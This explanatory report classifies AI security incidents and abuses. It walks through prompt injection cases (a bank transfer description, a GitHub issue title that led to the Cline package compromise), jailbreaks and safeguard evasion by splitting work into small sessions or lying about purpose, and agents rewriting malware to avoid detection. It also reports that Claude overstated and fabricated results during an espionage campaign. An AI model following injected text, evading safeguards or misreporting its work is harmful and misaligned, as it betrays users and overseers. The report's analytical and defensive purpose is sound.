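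Prompt injection attacks a model through the text it processes, without changing its weights. A language model receives its operator's instructions and outside material through the same channel, so it may treat a sentence in a document as an instruction. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to SQL injection, a decades-old attack in which a database runs commands that someone has typed into a form. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker doesn't interact with the model directly but plants the text where the model will later read it.

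*How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test at a European digital bank. The testers sent a customer account €0.02 and put an injection in the transfer description. When the customer asked the bank's assistant about recent transactions, it fetched the description, and the injection could turn its reply into a convincing phishing message. The attack required no access to the customer's phone. The testers' company sells security for AI agents, but the design they describe is common.

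Criminals are also trying indirect prompt injection. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the security company Zscaler had found websites with hidden text meant to steer AI agents into making cryptocurrency payments. *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks* (Underhill, 2026) reported that criminals were developing tools for such attacks.

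A legitimate company can also inject prompts. The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reports that in December 2026, Alibaba Cloud said it would stop sending AI agents prompts that sought data from their users' machines and the agents' operating instructions. The company had sent them to combat abuse of its services, but this still fits the definition of an attack because it was trying to make other people's agents act against their operators' wishes. The method subverts an agent's integrity to obtain information, so one attack can involve two of the security properties.

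### Availability

Some inputs take far more computation than others, so an attacker who can only send queries can still overload a system. Suppose the bank's chatbot can generate 100,000 words a minute and a normal answer is 200 words, so it can serve 500 customers a minute. An attacker can use up all of that capacity with 25 requests a minute that each produce 4,000 words. Customers then cannot get through, even though the model is unchanged and every answer may be correct. Limiting the length of answers would help, but it would disadvantage customers who need long ones.

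Stolen accounts can have a similar effect. *AI-Linked Breaches Mount as WorkOS, Northflank, Trigger.dev Disclose Hacks* (Arghire, 2026) reported that hackers had been stealing the access tokens that let software use AI services. They wanted the tokens for LLM-jacking, the security industry's term for running a model on a victim's account, which may leave the victim with the bill and an exhausted allowance.

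Poisoning can also make a model unavailable if the model becomes so inaccurate or offensive that nobody can use it. Microsoft took Tay offline within a day.

### Why patches work less well

In ordinary software, a programmer can often trace a security flaw to particular lines of code, correct them and release an update. A machine learning model has no such lines to correct, because its behaviour comes from many weights learned from data. Hoffmann notes that an effective patch may not exist or may cost too much, that patching can make the model perform worse or open new weaknesses, and that a defence against one attack often fails against others of the same kind.

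The payment model is a small example of the difficulty. If the bank responded to the fraud by changing the constant from −0.5 to −0.4, the altered payment would score 0.05 and the model would block it. But the model would also block every honest payment that used to score between −0.1 and 0, and the fraudster could get through again by changing each feature by slightly more than 0.06.

Published defences have a poor record. Vassilev and colleagues cite researchers who defeated 13 of them by tailoring attacks to each one. Detecting adversarial examples is about as hard as classifying them correctly. In adversarial training, developers add such examples to the training data with the right labels. This makes models more robust, but it takes more computation and usually lowers accuracy on normal inputs. Randomised smoothing classifies noisy versions of an input and takes the most common answer.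 For some inputs, developers can then prove that no change below a certain size will alter the result.

Different prompt injection attacks can exploit the same flaw. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) describes how four research teams broke AI agents in four different ways within ten days in July 2026, and attributes all four to one underlying flaw. Blocking any one of these routes would have left the flaw in place.

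Both Hoffmann and Vassilev et al. therefore recommend designing the whole system on the assumption that attacks on the model will sometimes succeed. For example, a bank could let its assistant summarise transactions but give it no means of sending money. Engineers can test and patch this kind of protection in the ordinary way.

### From experiments to real harm

Hoffmann (2025) found that most attacks in the AI Incident Database took place in experiments and did no real harm. In one, researchers showed that flaws in Tesla's Autopilot could make a car accelerate and veer into oncoming traffic. Catalogues of attacks are also weighted towards laboratory research in what the attacks target. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 500 recorded attacks, of which 54% targeted weaknesses in the model, 35% in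 the data and only 11% in deployment. The prompt thefts and stolen tokens of 2026, however, came through the surrounding software and services, as did a February 2026 attack on Cline, an open-source coding assistant.

Cline's developers used an AI bot to sort the issues (problem reports) posted on GitHub, the site that hosts Cline's code. According to *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026), a post on the grith.ai blog, the attacker put a prompt injection in an issue's title, and the bot followed it as an instruction. Gooding's *Cline CLI npm Package Compromised via Suspected Cache Poisoning Attack* describes a suspected next step, in which the injection let the attacker run commands in Cline's automated workflow and tamper with stored files that other jobs reused. The attacker obtained the token that Cline's developers used to publish new versions on npm, a public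 registry of software packages.

At 3:26 a.m. Pacific time on 17 February, the attacker used the token to publish an unauthorised version of Cline. OSV (2026), a database of software vulnerabilities, records that this version differed from the genuine one in a single file, which contained a command to install OpenClaw, a separate AI agent. People downloaded the unauthorised version roughly 4,000 times in the eight or so hours it was available. OpenClaw is not malicious, but it has wide access to any computer it runs on, and these users had not agreed to install it.

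The attack compromised the integrity of the bot, which followed the attacker's text, and the confidentiality of the developers' token. The rest was a conventional software supply-chain attack, which the developers could deal with in the usual way by publishing a corrected version. If the published accounts are right, the incident still passes the AI Incident Database's but-for test, because the attacker got the token through the bot.

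The attack on the AI coding assistant Cline began as an experiment. Adnan Khan, a security researcher, had reported the weakness and demonstrated it on a copy of Cline's code. *AI coding assistant Cline compromised, installs OpenClaw* quotes Khan as saying that "a different actor" found the demonstration and used it against Cline itself. A database that leaves out harmless demonstrations will give a better picture of harm, but it will miss some early warnings.

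### A reporting format for AI security incidents

Bieringer, Paeth and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, argue that existing reports record too little about attacks like this. They define an AI security incident as an event that actually or potentially affects the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an AI system and leads to one of the harms in the OECD's definition. They say this definition covers weaknesses that testers find before anyone exploits them, but that is hard to reconcile with the requirement that the event lead to harm.

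They asked twelve industry experts what a report should contain and arrived at 30 fields. Some are routine, such as the date and the reporter's name. The rest describe the AI system (including its version, intended use, and the sources of its data, weights and code), the attack, and the consequences. Based on the published accounts, some of the more distinctive fields might look like this for Cline.

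| Field | What it records | Cline, February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Materialisation status | Whether testers found the problem or an attacker exploited it | Both: Khan demonstrated it, then someone else exploited it |
| Root cause | The property or design choice that made the attack possible | The bot treated an issue title as an instruction |
| Malicious intent | Evidence that someone targeted the system's security on purpose | Yes |
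| Attack type | The kind of attack, from an existing framework | Indirect prompt injection, then suspected cache poisoning |
| Target asset | Whether the attack was aimed at the model alone | No, the publishing token was the prize |
| Access | Who could reach the model, its inputs and its data | Outsiders could write text that the bot processed |
| Security impact | Effect on confidentiality, integrity and availability | Integrity of the bot, confidentiality of the token |
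| Generalisation | Whether other AI systems may be vulnerable | Probably other bots that process public text and can run commands |

The well-established Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) programme handles ordinary security reports and gives each publicly known software flaw its own number. Bieringer and colleagues see two problems with relying on it for AI. First, whether an attack works on an AI model can depend on details such as its architecture and weights, which companies often keep secret and CVE has no way to record. Second, CVE catalogues weaknesses, but those of AI models are often already well known, and defenders lack information on whether and how anyone has exploited them.

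General AI incident databases cover harm of every kind and rely mostly on press reports and research papers, which seldom include details of who had access to what or which defences failed. Few of the nine collections that Bieringer and colleagues compared accepted reports directly from the people involved, and even fewer accepted anonymous ones.

The case against relying on existing reports is convincing, but it is less clear that people would fill in the new form. Bieringer and colleagues concede that the number of questions may seem a burden, and describe their list as an ideal rather than a minimum. Three of them tested the form on existing incidents and mostly agreed with one another, except on matters such as how to classify harm and whether other systems were at risk. The test is weak because they had designed the form themselves. The AI Incident Database already offers optional fields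 for detailed classification, but Krawczyk and colleagues found that most of its reports contain only the basic fields. Companies also have a reason to leave out details of a valuable model, although Bieringer and colleagues suggest that a trusted third party could hold those details.

The format also predates the recent attacks on agents. Bieringer and colleagues acknowledge that it does not yet handle AI agents or systems that combine several models. In the Cline case, one AI system gave the attacker a way in, a second carried the unauthorised command and a third ended up on users' computers. A reporter would have to choose which one to describe in the eleven fields about "the AI system".

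## Abuses of AI systems

In an abuse, the AI system does more or less what its user wants, and the user wants to do harm. Making the system more accurate does not prevent the harm and can make it worse. A better voice-cloning tool, for instance, lets a fraudster imitate the voice of somebody's daughter more convincingly. AI companies now regularly publish reports on people they have caught using their models to do harm.

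### Misuse and harm by design

The difference between misuse and harm by design matters mainly for deciding whom to act against. Hoffmann gives the example of users of the forum 4chan, who in 2023 used a voice generator from the company ElevenLabs to make hateful fake recordings of celebrities. This was misuse, because ElevenLabs had not built its product for that purpose. A developer whose product is misused can refuse certain requests, close accounts and pass evidence to the police. In harm by design, the developer shares the user's aim or profits from it, so there is little point in asking it for safeguards. A court or regulator has to stop the developer, or the companies it depends on have to stop serving it.

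Sometimes only the developer intends harm. The online marketplaces Naver, Coupang and Amazon India allegedly rigged their search and recommendation algorithms to favour their own products, and Hoffmann classifies this case as harm by design. The remedy is competition law, because shoppers had no part in the scheme and restricting what they could do would achieve nothing.

### Sexual deepfakes from purpose-built apps

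A "nudify" app turns a photograph of a clothed person into a fake nude. According to the publication Indicator, the Crush AI network of websites needs only one photo to produce a video of a real person undressing. The AI edits the images, but the developer builds, advertises and sells the service, and the customer chooses the victim, usually a woman or girl, and decides what to do with the pictures.

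Developers of these apps can be hard to reach. In August 2024 David Chiu, the city attorney of San Francisco, sued the operators of 16 such websites. Fortune (2024) reported that the sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere, and that their operators can be difficult to identify. Ten sites had shut down by June 2025 (San Francisco City Attorney, 2025). One defendant, Briver LLC, agreed to pay $100,000 and never to run such a site again. But new targets for lawsuits kept appearing, and by February 2026 Chiu had sued the operators of 22 nudifiers (Mantzarlis, 2026).

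Chiu and others have therefore also targeted the services that bring these developers customers and money. CBS News' *Meta files lawsuit against maker of "nudify" app technology* describes a 2025 case in Hong Kong in which Meta tried to stop Crush AI's owner from advertising on its platforms, where thousands of ads for Crush AI had appeared. In July 2026 Chiu wrote to Apple and Google about 13 apps in their stores. The companies had 28 days to remove the apps and stop doing business with their developers. Malwarebytes' *AI nudify apps spark legal scrutiny of Apple and Google's profits* (2026) notes that the letters concern payment systems more than content moderation. Two years earlier, Fortune had described such apps as unavailable in phone app stores.

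The OECD's monitor lists *San Francisco Orders Apple and Google to Remove AI 'Nudify' Apps* (2026) because creating nude images of people without their consent violates human rights. General chatbots have produced sexual images of real people too, but those cases also involve the chatbots' safeguards.

### Google DeepMind's 2024 study

Fake nudes were already a common abuse of generative AI in 2023. *Generative AI Misuse* (Marchal, Xu and colleagues, 2024), a study from Google DeepMind and two other Google organisations, analysed 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024, found by searching news reports, blogs and social media.

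Marchal and colleagues divided the tactics into those that exploit a model's abilities, such as cloning a politician's voice, and those that compromise the model itself, such as jailbreaking. This is close to the division between abuses and attacks, although they call both "misuse". Nearly nine in ten cases exploited a model's abilities. All but two of the compromises were demonstrations by researchers. The exceptions were a tool that lets artists make their images unsuitable for AI training and an uncensored chatbot.

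The study's main finding was that most abuse required little technical skill. People used widely available tools to commit familiar kinds of abuse more cheaply, above all to impersonate others. In one case, a finance worker transferred $25 million after a video call in which fraudsters used AI to impersonate several colleagues. The most common goals were to influence public opinion (27%), to make money from products and services (21%) and to commit fraud (18%). These percentages count each tactic in a case separately, for a total of 249. Only three of those served cyberattacks.

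A study based on public reports will miss covert operations that succeed, and Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that impersonation may simply attract more press attention. They also included behaviour that is hard to call abuse, such as politicians using AI copies of their own voices to address voters in the voters' native languages without saying that the recordings were synthetic.

### Fraud by impersonation

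OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes an old kind of fraud, aimed at people who had already lost money to scams. The criminals, very likely in Cambodia, posed as lawyers who could recover the money, and also as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They used ChatGPT mostly to translate messages to and from their victims, sometimes asking for a reply in the style of a lawyer. It also wrote advertisements for at least six fake law firms and produced a fake membership card for the New York State Bar Association. The criminals themselves ran the websites and private chats, and demanded fees such as 15% of the supposedly recovered sum.

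Abusers can also have AI converse with the people they deceive. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a studio in China that advertised its more than 20 dating apps as fully human but used Claude, Anthropic's own model, to play most of the people on them. In two weeks of April 2026, more than 4,700 invented personas sent about 2.36 million messages to at least 25,000 people. Sending that many by hand would have taken about 350 workers, each writing one message a minute for eight hours a day. The studio also hired some real people, whose profiles made up about a quarter of those users saw. They made live video calls and followed users on social media, which Claude could not do, and this persuaded users that the apps were genuine.

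This was misuse of Anthropic's general model, but the apps were also harm by design, because the studio built them to deceive the people who paid for them. An abuse can therefore fall into both categories when one company builds a product on another's model, and more than one party can then intervene. Anthropic banned the accounts and sent details to Apple and Google, which could act against the apps.

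### Influence operations

In an influence operation, someone tries to sway public opinion while hiding who they are. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes one such operation and separates the AI's part from the rest. Operators who were very likely in Russia promoted the "International Burke Institute", a supposed think tank in Israel whose index of national sovereignty flattered Russia. They used ChatGPT to write social media posts and replies, mostly in English, and to make logos for a dozen Telegram channels. ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles. OpenAI checked 36 and found that 34 had been copied from elsewhere, some with the wrong author, such as an article on migration credited to an Australian food scientist.

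The posts mostly had few views, although the Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers. Another case suggests that the audience for AI-written text depends partly on which account posts it. A user linked to the Russian network Rybar generated seven posts with a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X. One got more than 150,000 views on an account with over 600,000 followers, while another got 57 views on an account with 827 followers.

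AI can help build the tools for a propaganda campaign as well as write its posts. Anthropic found that an Istanbul company had used Claude to build an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia. The software combined census and voter data for all 222 parliamentary constituencies and managed about a thousand fake accounts on X, which it made look established before using them. People chose the targets and sold access. Anthropic found no evidence that the campaign had spread into genuine online communities, so here too the capacity to produce a lot of propaganda is not evidence that it persuaded anyone.

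### Attacks on ordinary computer networks

When hackers use AI to break into an ordinary network, the AI is the tool and the network is the target, so the incident is an abuse even though people usually call it an attack. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes the best-documented early case. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group, and confirmed a handful of break-ins.

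The group had built software that split each operation into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the tactical work. The times below come from two examples in Anthropic's report.

| Stage | What Claude did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Very little | Picked the organisations and set up the operation |
| Breaking in | Scanned the network, found a weakness, wrote and tested code to exploit it, and used it once approved (1–4 hours) | Reviewed the findings and approved the break-in (2–10 minutes) |
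| Stealing data | Logged in with stolen credentials, copied account details, created a hidden account for later access and sorted the data by intelligence value (2–6 hours) | Approved what to take (5–20 minutes) |

Most of the hacking tools were standard open-source ones. Claude added labour and speed, performing several operations a second at the busiest times. However, it often overstated its results and sometimes made them up, for example by reporting credentials that did not work, so the group had to check its results.

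Later cases show more automation. Anthropic describes a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mainly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Its AI agents monitored whether security products detected its malware, then rewrote the malware until it escaped detection. The human operator intervened mostly to refine the instructions. This weakens a standard defence, because attackers used to have to spend time replacing malware once it was identified.

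An Anthropic analysis of 832 accounts banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026 found that the most dangerous users now differ from the rest in how well they organise AI systems to work together, rather than in technical skill. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026) adds that 67.3% of the accounts, or about 560, used AI to make offensive tools such as malware. Marchal and colleagues' 2024 finding that abusers need little skill may still hold, but it is no longer reassuring, because an unskilled person can now carry out a sophisticated attack.

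The older picture remains more accurate for fraud and influence operations. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) found that abusers were mostly adding AI to their existing methods and often used models from several companies.

These sources don't show how much the share of cyberattacks among abuses has grown since 2024, because they collected cases differently. Marchal and colleagues counted public reports, whereas the companies search their own users' activity and choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its 2026 cases are the most notable ones, not typical misuse.

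### Preventing misuse without making a system useless

Someone might ask an AI system to scan a company's network for weaknesses and write a program that proves one of them is real. If the company hired this person to test its security, the request is harmless and the answer may prevent a break-in, but an intruder would use the same answer to begin one. A filter that checks only the request can't distinguish the two, so if it refuses 90% of such requests from intruders, it will also refuse 90% of them from honest testers.

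Hoffmann calls the conflict between preventing misuse and allowing legitimate use the misuse-use trade-off. Safeguards that stop a model from writing phishing emails will probably also stop it from writing some ordinary emails, and safeguards against malware may make it worse at harmless programming. Hoffmann concludes that, with current methods, a system nobody could misuse would often be barely useful.

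Developers can get round this by using information beyond the request, such as who is asking and what else the account has done. For biology research that could also help to make weapons, Anthropic favours filters on the most dangerous material combined with "trusted access" programmes for users whose legitimacy it can verify. A university laboratory can easily prove who it is, but an independent researcher may not be able to. The developer also has to keep more data about everyone.

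Users can also lie about their purpose, as the Chinese espionage group did when it told Claude that its members worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were running defensive tests. Each small task looked legitimate in isolation. In another case, Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was developing malware, but its safeguards worked less consistently when the user spread the work over smaller sessions. On the dating apps, the instructions to Claude read like those of an ordinary role-play service, and no single conversation revealed how the studio made its money. Developers therefore need to look for patterns across conversations and accounts, so they usually catch an abuse after it has begun.

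Even when a model refuses a harmful request, the user may just go elsewhere. In October 2025 a person linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, now prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, which had evidently gone ahead without its help. Refusals are still worthwhile, since they can slow an abuser down or force them to use a weaker model. But some protection has to come from outside the model. For example, a company can require staff to confirm large payments by calling a known number, which would protect it from a fake video call whichever model the fraudsters had used.

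### Lawful military and police systems

It can be legal to build and use AI to do harm. An army that uses AI to find targets intends to kill or injure enemy soldiers, and police who use it to find a suspect intend to take away that person's liberty. Hoffmann still classes such systems as harm by design, because they can do harm without any malfunction or misuse.

A developer's rules are a poor guide to whether a use is lawful. Anthropic's usage policy prohibits weapons development, and its 2026 report describes a user in China who drafted specifications for a system to intercept torpedoes. This was misuse in Hoffmann's sense because it went against the developer's wishes, but navies may lawfully defend their ships. Working for a state does not make a use lawful either. The same report describes how the builder of a surveillance platform for Mali's intelligence service designed it to bypass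 a legal requirement for court orders.

A more sensible approach is to reserve "abuse" for intended harm that the law or basic rights forbid, and to classify each event separately. A commander who deliberately uses a targeting system against civilians is abusing it. If the system mistakes a family car for a military vehicle, that is a failure, even though its developer built it to help kill people. A lawful strike on a soldier is neither, although it would still be an incident under a literal reading of the OECD's definition, because someone was injured. The drawback of this approach is that it requires a legal judgement, which incident database editors can seldom make from press reports, especially during a war.

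Governance also has a different aim here. A city can try to eliminate nudify apps, but a government that has decided to keep an army will try to limit the harm to what is necessary. To limit it, Hoffmann recommends written rules on when people may rely on AI, clear responsibility for each decision, and oversight bodies with the power to investigate violations. Those bodies need enough independence from the army or police force to rule against it.

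## Incidents that belong to two or three classes

An incident can involve a developer's mistake, an attacker who exploits it and a fraudster who profits from the result, and no single class describes all three. It is better to list the chain of events from deployment to harm and classify each one separately.

Hoffmann first uses the chain to decide whether an incident counts as AI harm, which requires a direct link between the system's behaviour and the harm. Writing out the chain also shows where causes combine. For example, people often attack an AI system in order to misuse it. A model can make errors that the person overseeing it fails to notice. A system designed to do harm can also malfunction and do more harm than its designer intended.

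### Labelling each link in the chain

Suppose the following happens to the bank with the chatbot:

1. An engineer connects the chatbot to the customer database and mistakenly gives it access to every account, not just the account of the customer who has logged in.
2. A stranger types instructions that make the chatbot list customers with large savings.
3. The stranger has another company's AI system write each of them a personal letter about a fake investment.
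4. Twelve customers send money.

An event's class depends on whether an adversary is acting and whether an AI system is the tool, the target or the source of the harm. The engineer's mistake is a failure, the stranger's instructions are an attack, and the letters are an abuse. The payments are the harm and involve no AI.

We can then apply the AI Incident Database's but-for test to each event by asking whether the harm would still have happened without it. The chatbot would have had no list to reveal if the engineer had not made the mistake, and the mistake might have done no harm for years without the stranger's instructions. But the stranger could still have written the letters by hand if the second AI system had not been available, though perhaps to fewer people. The incident belongs to all three classes, but the abuse contributed least, so the bank would gain more from correcting the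 chatbot's permissions than from asking the other company to improve its filters.

The chain can begin before deployment, as when someone poisons training data or develops a nudify app. Hoffmann considers only attacks on systems already in use, because those are the relevant ones in the AI Incident Database. In principle, one could trace the chain back indefinitely, to whoever hired the engineer or approved the budget, so a sensible place to start is the earliest act that somebody should have done differently.

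### Are jailbreaks attacks or misuse?

When someone gets past a model's safeguards and uses the output to hurt others, the incident is an attack followed by an abuse. In the incidents Hoffmann studied, attackers often aimed to get around these safeguards. Soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT, users got it to produce violent and discriminatory text, as well as instructions for crimes. Hackers have since jailbroken several companies' models to produce phishing emails, scam websites and malware.

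An attack or an abuse can also occur alone. A researcher who jailbreaks a model and reports the weakness to its developer has attacked the system but harmed nobody. A fraudster can abuse a chatbot without a jailbreak by asking it to translate a friendly letter to a victim.

Taxonomies classify jailbreaks differently. Hoffmann counts them as attacks. In *Standardized Threat Taxonomy for AI Security, Governance, and Regulatory Compliance*, Huwyler (2025) counts jailbreaks and prompt injection as misuse, along with deepfakes, disinformation and "shadow AI" (staff using AI tools their employer has not approved). Huwyler's separate "adversarial" category includes adversarial examples, model extraction and attempts to overload a model.

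Their purposes partly explain the difference. Hoffmann wants to know how harm comes about, to help prevent it. Huwyler wants to help organisations estimate what AI risks could cost them, and associates misuse mainly with legal costs and damage to reputation. If a company's chatbot writes something vile, the company may suffer much the same embarrassment whether the user tricked the chatbot or simply asked for it.

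Even so, the placement fits poorly with Huwyler's own definitions. The adversarial category covers harmful inputs designed to mislead a running model, and a jailbreak is such an input. Prompt injection fits the misuse category even less well, because the user is often the victim. In the Bunq test, the customer was using the assistant properly, and the adversary was whoever had sent the payment. Someone who saw this reported as "misuse" might wrongly suspect the customer.

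The choice of class also affects statistics. Huwyler classified 133 incidents that the AI Incident Database had recorded between late May and mid-November 2025, and put 81 of them (61%) under misuse. This is not a count of abuses in the three-way scheme. If 20 of the 81 depended on a jailbreak or a prompt injection, for example, counting them as attacks would lower the share of misuse to 46%. Huwyler is also inconsistent about the results, and lists unreliable outputs and biases as the most common failures when describing the method, but puts misuse far ahead of both in the results themselves.

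Labeling the jailbreak and the later harm separately resolves most of the disagreement. NIST's category of misuse enablement already separates the two. Separate labels also make it clearer who should respond. The developer's engineers can strengthen the safeguard, while the staff who investigate suspicious accounts look for the fraud, as they would have to even without a jailbreak.

A novelist might jailbreak a chatbot to get a violent scene that it refuses to write. The novelist intends to subvert the system and so meets the definition of an adversary, though "attack" can seem a harsh word for this. If nobody is harmed, there is usually no incident to classify.

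### The missing check in Meta's support assistant

In March 2026 Meta announced an AI support assistant for Facebook and Instagram that could answer questions and act on people's accounts, including by resetting passwords (Meta, 2026). Meta had also begun to offer it to some people in the United States and Canada who could not log in. Helping someone who can't log in is riskier than helping someone who has, because the first person has not yet proved who they are.

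Hackers discovered that they could ask the assistant to send a password reset to their own email address. Krebs on Security (2026) reported that pro-Iranian images briefly appeared on the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force. The hackers also said they had taken short account names, which could allegedly be resold for more than half a million dollars.

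The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) dates the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later, and gives the number of people affected as 20,225. This number is probably a maximum, although *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) treats it as a minimum. Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to the attorney general of Nebraska, describes its count of 37 Nebraska users as an upper bound, because some of the logins may have come from the accounts' real owners. The total of 20,225 probably has the same basis.

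#### Which link was at fault?

In the letter, Meta wrote that the tool "worked properly and functioned as intended" and blamed a bug in a separate part of the code. The system should have rejected any request whose email address did not match the one on the account, but it sent the reset link to the new address. If Meta's explanation is right, the fault lay in conventional software around the AI.

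Outside observers disagreed about what to call the hackers' part. The Decoder's *Hackers hijacked high-profile Instagram accounts by simply asking Meta's AI chatbot* calls it a prompt injection. It also reports that the case has been described as a "confused deputy", the security term for a program that uses its greater privileges on behalf of the person asking. Willison (2026) thinks the trick "hardly even qualifies" as an injection and blames Meta for letting a chatbot skip account recovery steps. A threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compared it to talking a human support worker into giving access to an account.

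Willison's criticism is compatible with Meta's explanation. A language model cannot reliably tell an account's owner from an impostor by what they type, so the identity check had to happen outside the model. But "functioned as intended" is a weak defence, because Meta built and deployed both the assistant and the code that should have checked the address.

The fault also existed before any hacker used it. If an honest user had mistyped their own address by one letter, the system could have sent the reset link to a stranger. The missing check was therefore a failure even without the hackers. Their requests were simple, but they were still an attack because the hackers deliberately got the system to do something its operator did not allow.

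Meta's explanation makes it unclear whether this was an AI incident at all. If the same bug had been behind an ordinary web form, hackers could have typed their addresses there instead. But the faulty code was part of the process the AI tool used to reset passwords, and Meta shut down that process by disabling the tool. Counting it as an AI incident therefore seems reasonable on the published evidence, although the AI provided access and did not make the error itself.

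The table sets out the chain.

| Event | Who acted | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Meta lets the assistant reset passwords for people who have not logged in | Meta | Deployment decision, harmless if the checks work |
| The system does not compare the new email address with the one on the account | Meta | Failure |
| Hackers ask for reset links to their own addresses | Hackers | Attack |
| In some cases, hackers reportedly use AI video to pass an identity check | Hackers | Abuse of the video generator, attack on the check |
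| Hackers change passwords and enter accounts | Hackers | Account theft, the first harm |
| Hackers deface accounts or offer names for sale | Hackers | Further harm, with no AI needed |

The identity check in the fourth row would put the incident in all three classes. The Decoder reports that when Meta's automated system asked for proof of identity, hackers turned victims' public photos into realistic selfie videos. This claim came from a security blog, The CyberSec Guru, and Meta did not mention it in the letter, so it is less certain than the missing email check.

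The account owners could also have stopped the hackers by using two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent by text message. It prevented the hackers from logging in even after a password reset. Meta's advice to turn it on is useful, but it does not make the owners responsible for a check that Meta had left out.

#### Three databases, three descriptions

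Three sources describe this incident differently. The OECD's *Hackers Exploit Meta AI Chatbot to Hijack Instagram Accounts* (2026) attributes the harm to a "malfunction in its security logic", which treats the incident as a failure. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) classifies it under security vulnerabilities and attacks. The AI Incident Database's *Meta AI Support Bot Reportedly Enabled Takeovers of High-Profile Instagram Accounts* (2026) lists the hackers as deployers alongside Meta and Instagram. This is closest to abuse, because it treats the assistant as the hackers' tool.

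Each description is accurate for part of the chain. The dates differ for a similar reason. The AI Incident Database gives an approximate date of 31 May, when Meta discovered the problem, while Allmendinger and colleagues use 17 April, when the harm began. A researcher measuring how quickly companies respond to incidents would get very different results from the two dates.

### Grok and the absence of a strong safeguard

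Around January 2026, people used Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, to make sexualised images of real people without their consent. The users' actions were abuse. How to classify the company's part depends on what safeguards, if any, were in place to block such requests.

If users had to trick Grok into complying, they also attacked it. If Grok had a safeguard that should have blocked the request but didn't, the incident was also a failure. If it had no such safeguard, Grok made no error in the narrow sense, because it did what the user asked. Releasing it in that state could still count as a failure, since Burt and Hall include negligence in that class. If a company offered such a feature because it wanted people to make these pictures, the case would be harm by design, like a nudify app.

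In January 2026 the British communications regulator Ofcom and the European Commission each opened an investigation into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks to users. Both investigations concerned X's conduct as the deployer, which is separate from whether a particular user broke the law by making a picture.

A missing safeguard is not always a fault, because some safeguards would also block legitimate requests. But few people have a legitimate reason to request a sexualised picture of a real person without that person's consent, so refusing these requests would block very little legitimate use.

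Developers can also find out in advance how easily people could misuse a model. Hoffmann describes testing whether the model can do the harmful task at all, and how well it does it compared with the means people already have. Suppose testers send an image generator 200 requests to undress people in photographs and it complies with 150. A company that then releases it unchanged could hardly call the resulting pictures unforeseeable. Even though nudify apps already exist, an image tool inside a social network adds to the risk, because the user doesn't have to look for an app and the victim's friends and colleagues may already be there to see the picture.

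### The "Jewish baby stroller" search results

An incident that the AI Incident Database dates to 2017 looks like an attack, although nobody broke into a computer system. According to Hoffmann, antisemitic groups posted pictures of portable ovens on wheels online with the label "Jewish baby stroller". Google's image search matched queries to the text next to pictures on web pages. Because no such product exists, Google had only the offensive pictures to show and put them at the top. Researchers call the lack of genuine material for a search term, whether total or nearly so, a data void.

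Hoffmann classifies the case as misuse. It also resembles data poisoning, because people supplied false information to change what a system would return. It could still count as an attack even though no one broke in, since many attacks on AI systems violate no access rule.

A more useful test is whether the system stopped doing its job. The spammers who tried to poison Gmail's filter wanted it to misclassify messages it would otherwise have classified correctly, and the users who poisoned the Tay chatbot changed how it talked. Google's image search still matched words as before, and the false labels displaced no genuine pictures, so the incident is better classed as misuse. Getting the same pictures to the top of the results for "baby stroller" would have been an attack on the system's integrity, because the groups would have had to defeat Google's ranking of the genuine pictures that countless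 shops have for that term.

The result of this test depends on how one describes the system's job. The image search did match words, but if its job is to give people useful results, the groups made it fail, and the incident was an attack as well as an abuse. The case of the trolls who reported TikTok posts en masse is easier to classify, because they made the moderation system remove posts that broke no rules.

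Google's part in the incident should also be classified. A search engine that puts the best match at the top, however poor, makes it easy for anyone who finds a data void to fill it. This design weakness would remain even if the groups disappeared.

A similar result can arise without a campaign to manipulate a search engine. According to Hoffmann, an audit of Amazon found that searches for popular vaccine-related terms ranked products with false information above accurate ones. People who had looked at the misleading products also saw more of them on their Amazon home pages. Hoffmann classifies this as integration harm, because Amazon's algorithms were meant to promote popular and relevant products and spread misinformation as a side effect. Both companies' systems ranked harmful material highly while working more or less normally. Better ranking could help in both cases, but finding the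 manipulators would help only in Google's.

### Intention as a scale

Under the three classes, either an adversary meant harm or subversion, or nobody did. Hoffmann's spectrum of intention also includes negligence and recklessness. The table shows four positions on such a spectrum, illustrated with ways the bank's chatbot might reveal customers' balances.

| Position | State of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
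| Accident | The party could not reasonably have foreseen the harm | The bank tests the identity check, but a supplier's unannounced update later disables it |
| Negligence | The party should have foreseen the harm but did not | The bank never tests whether the chatbot checks identities |
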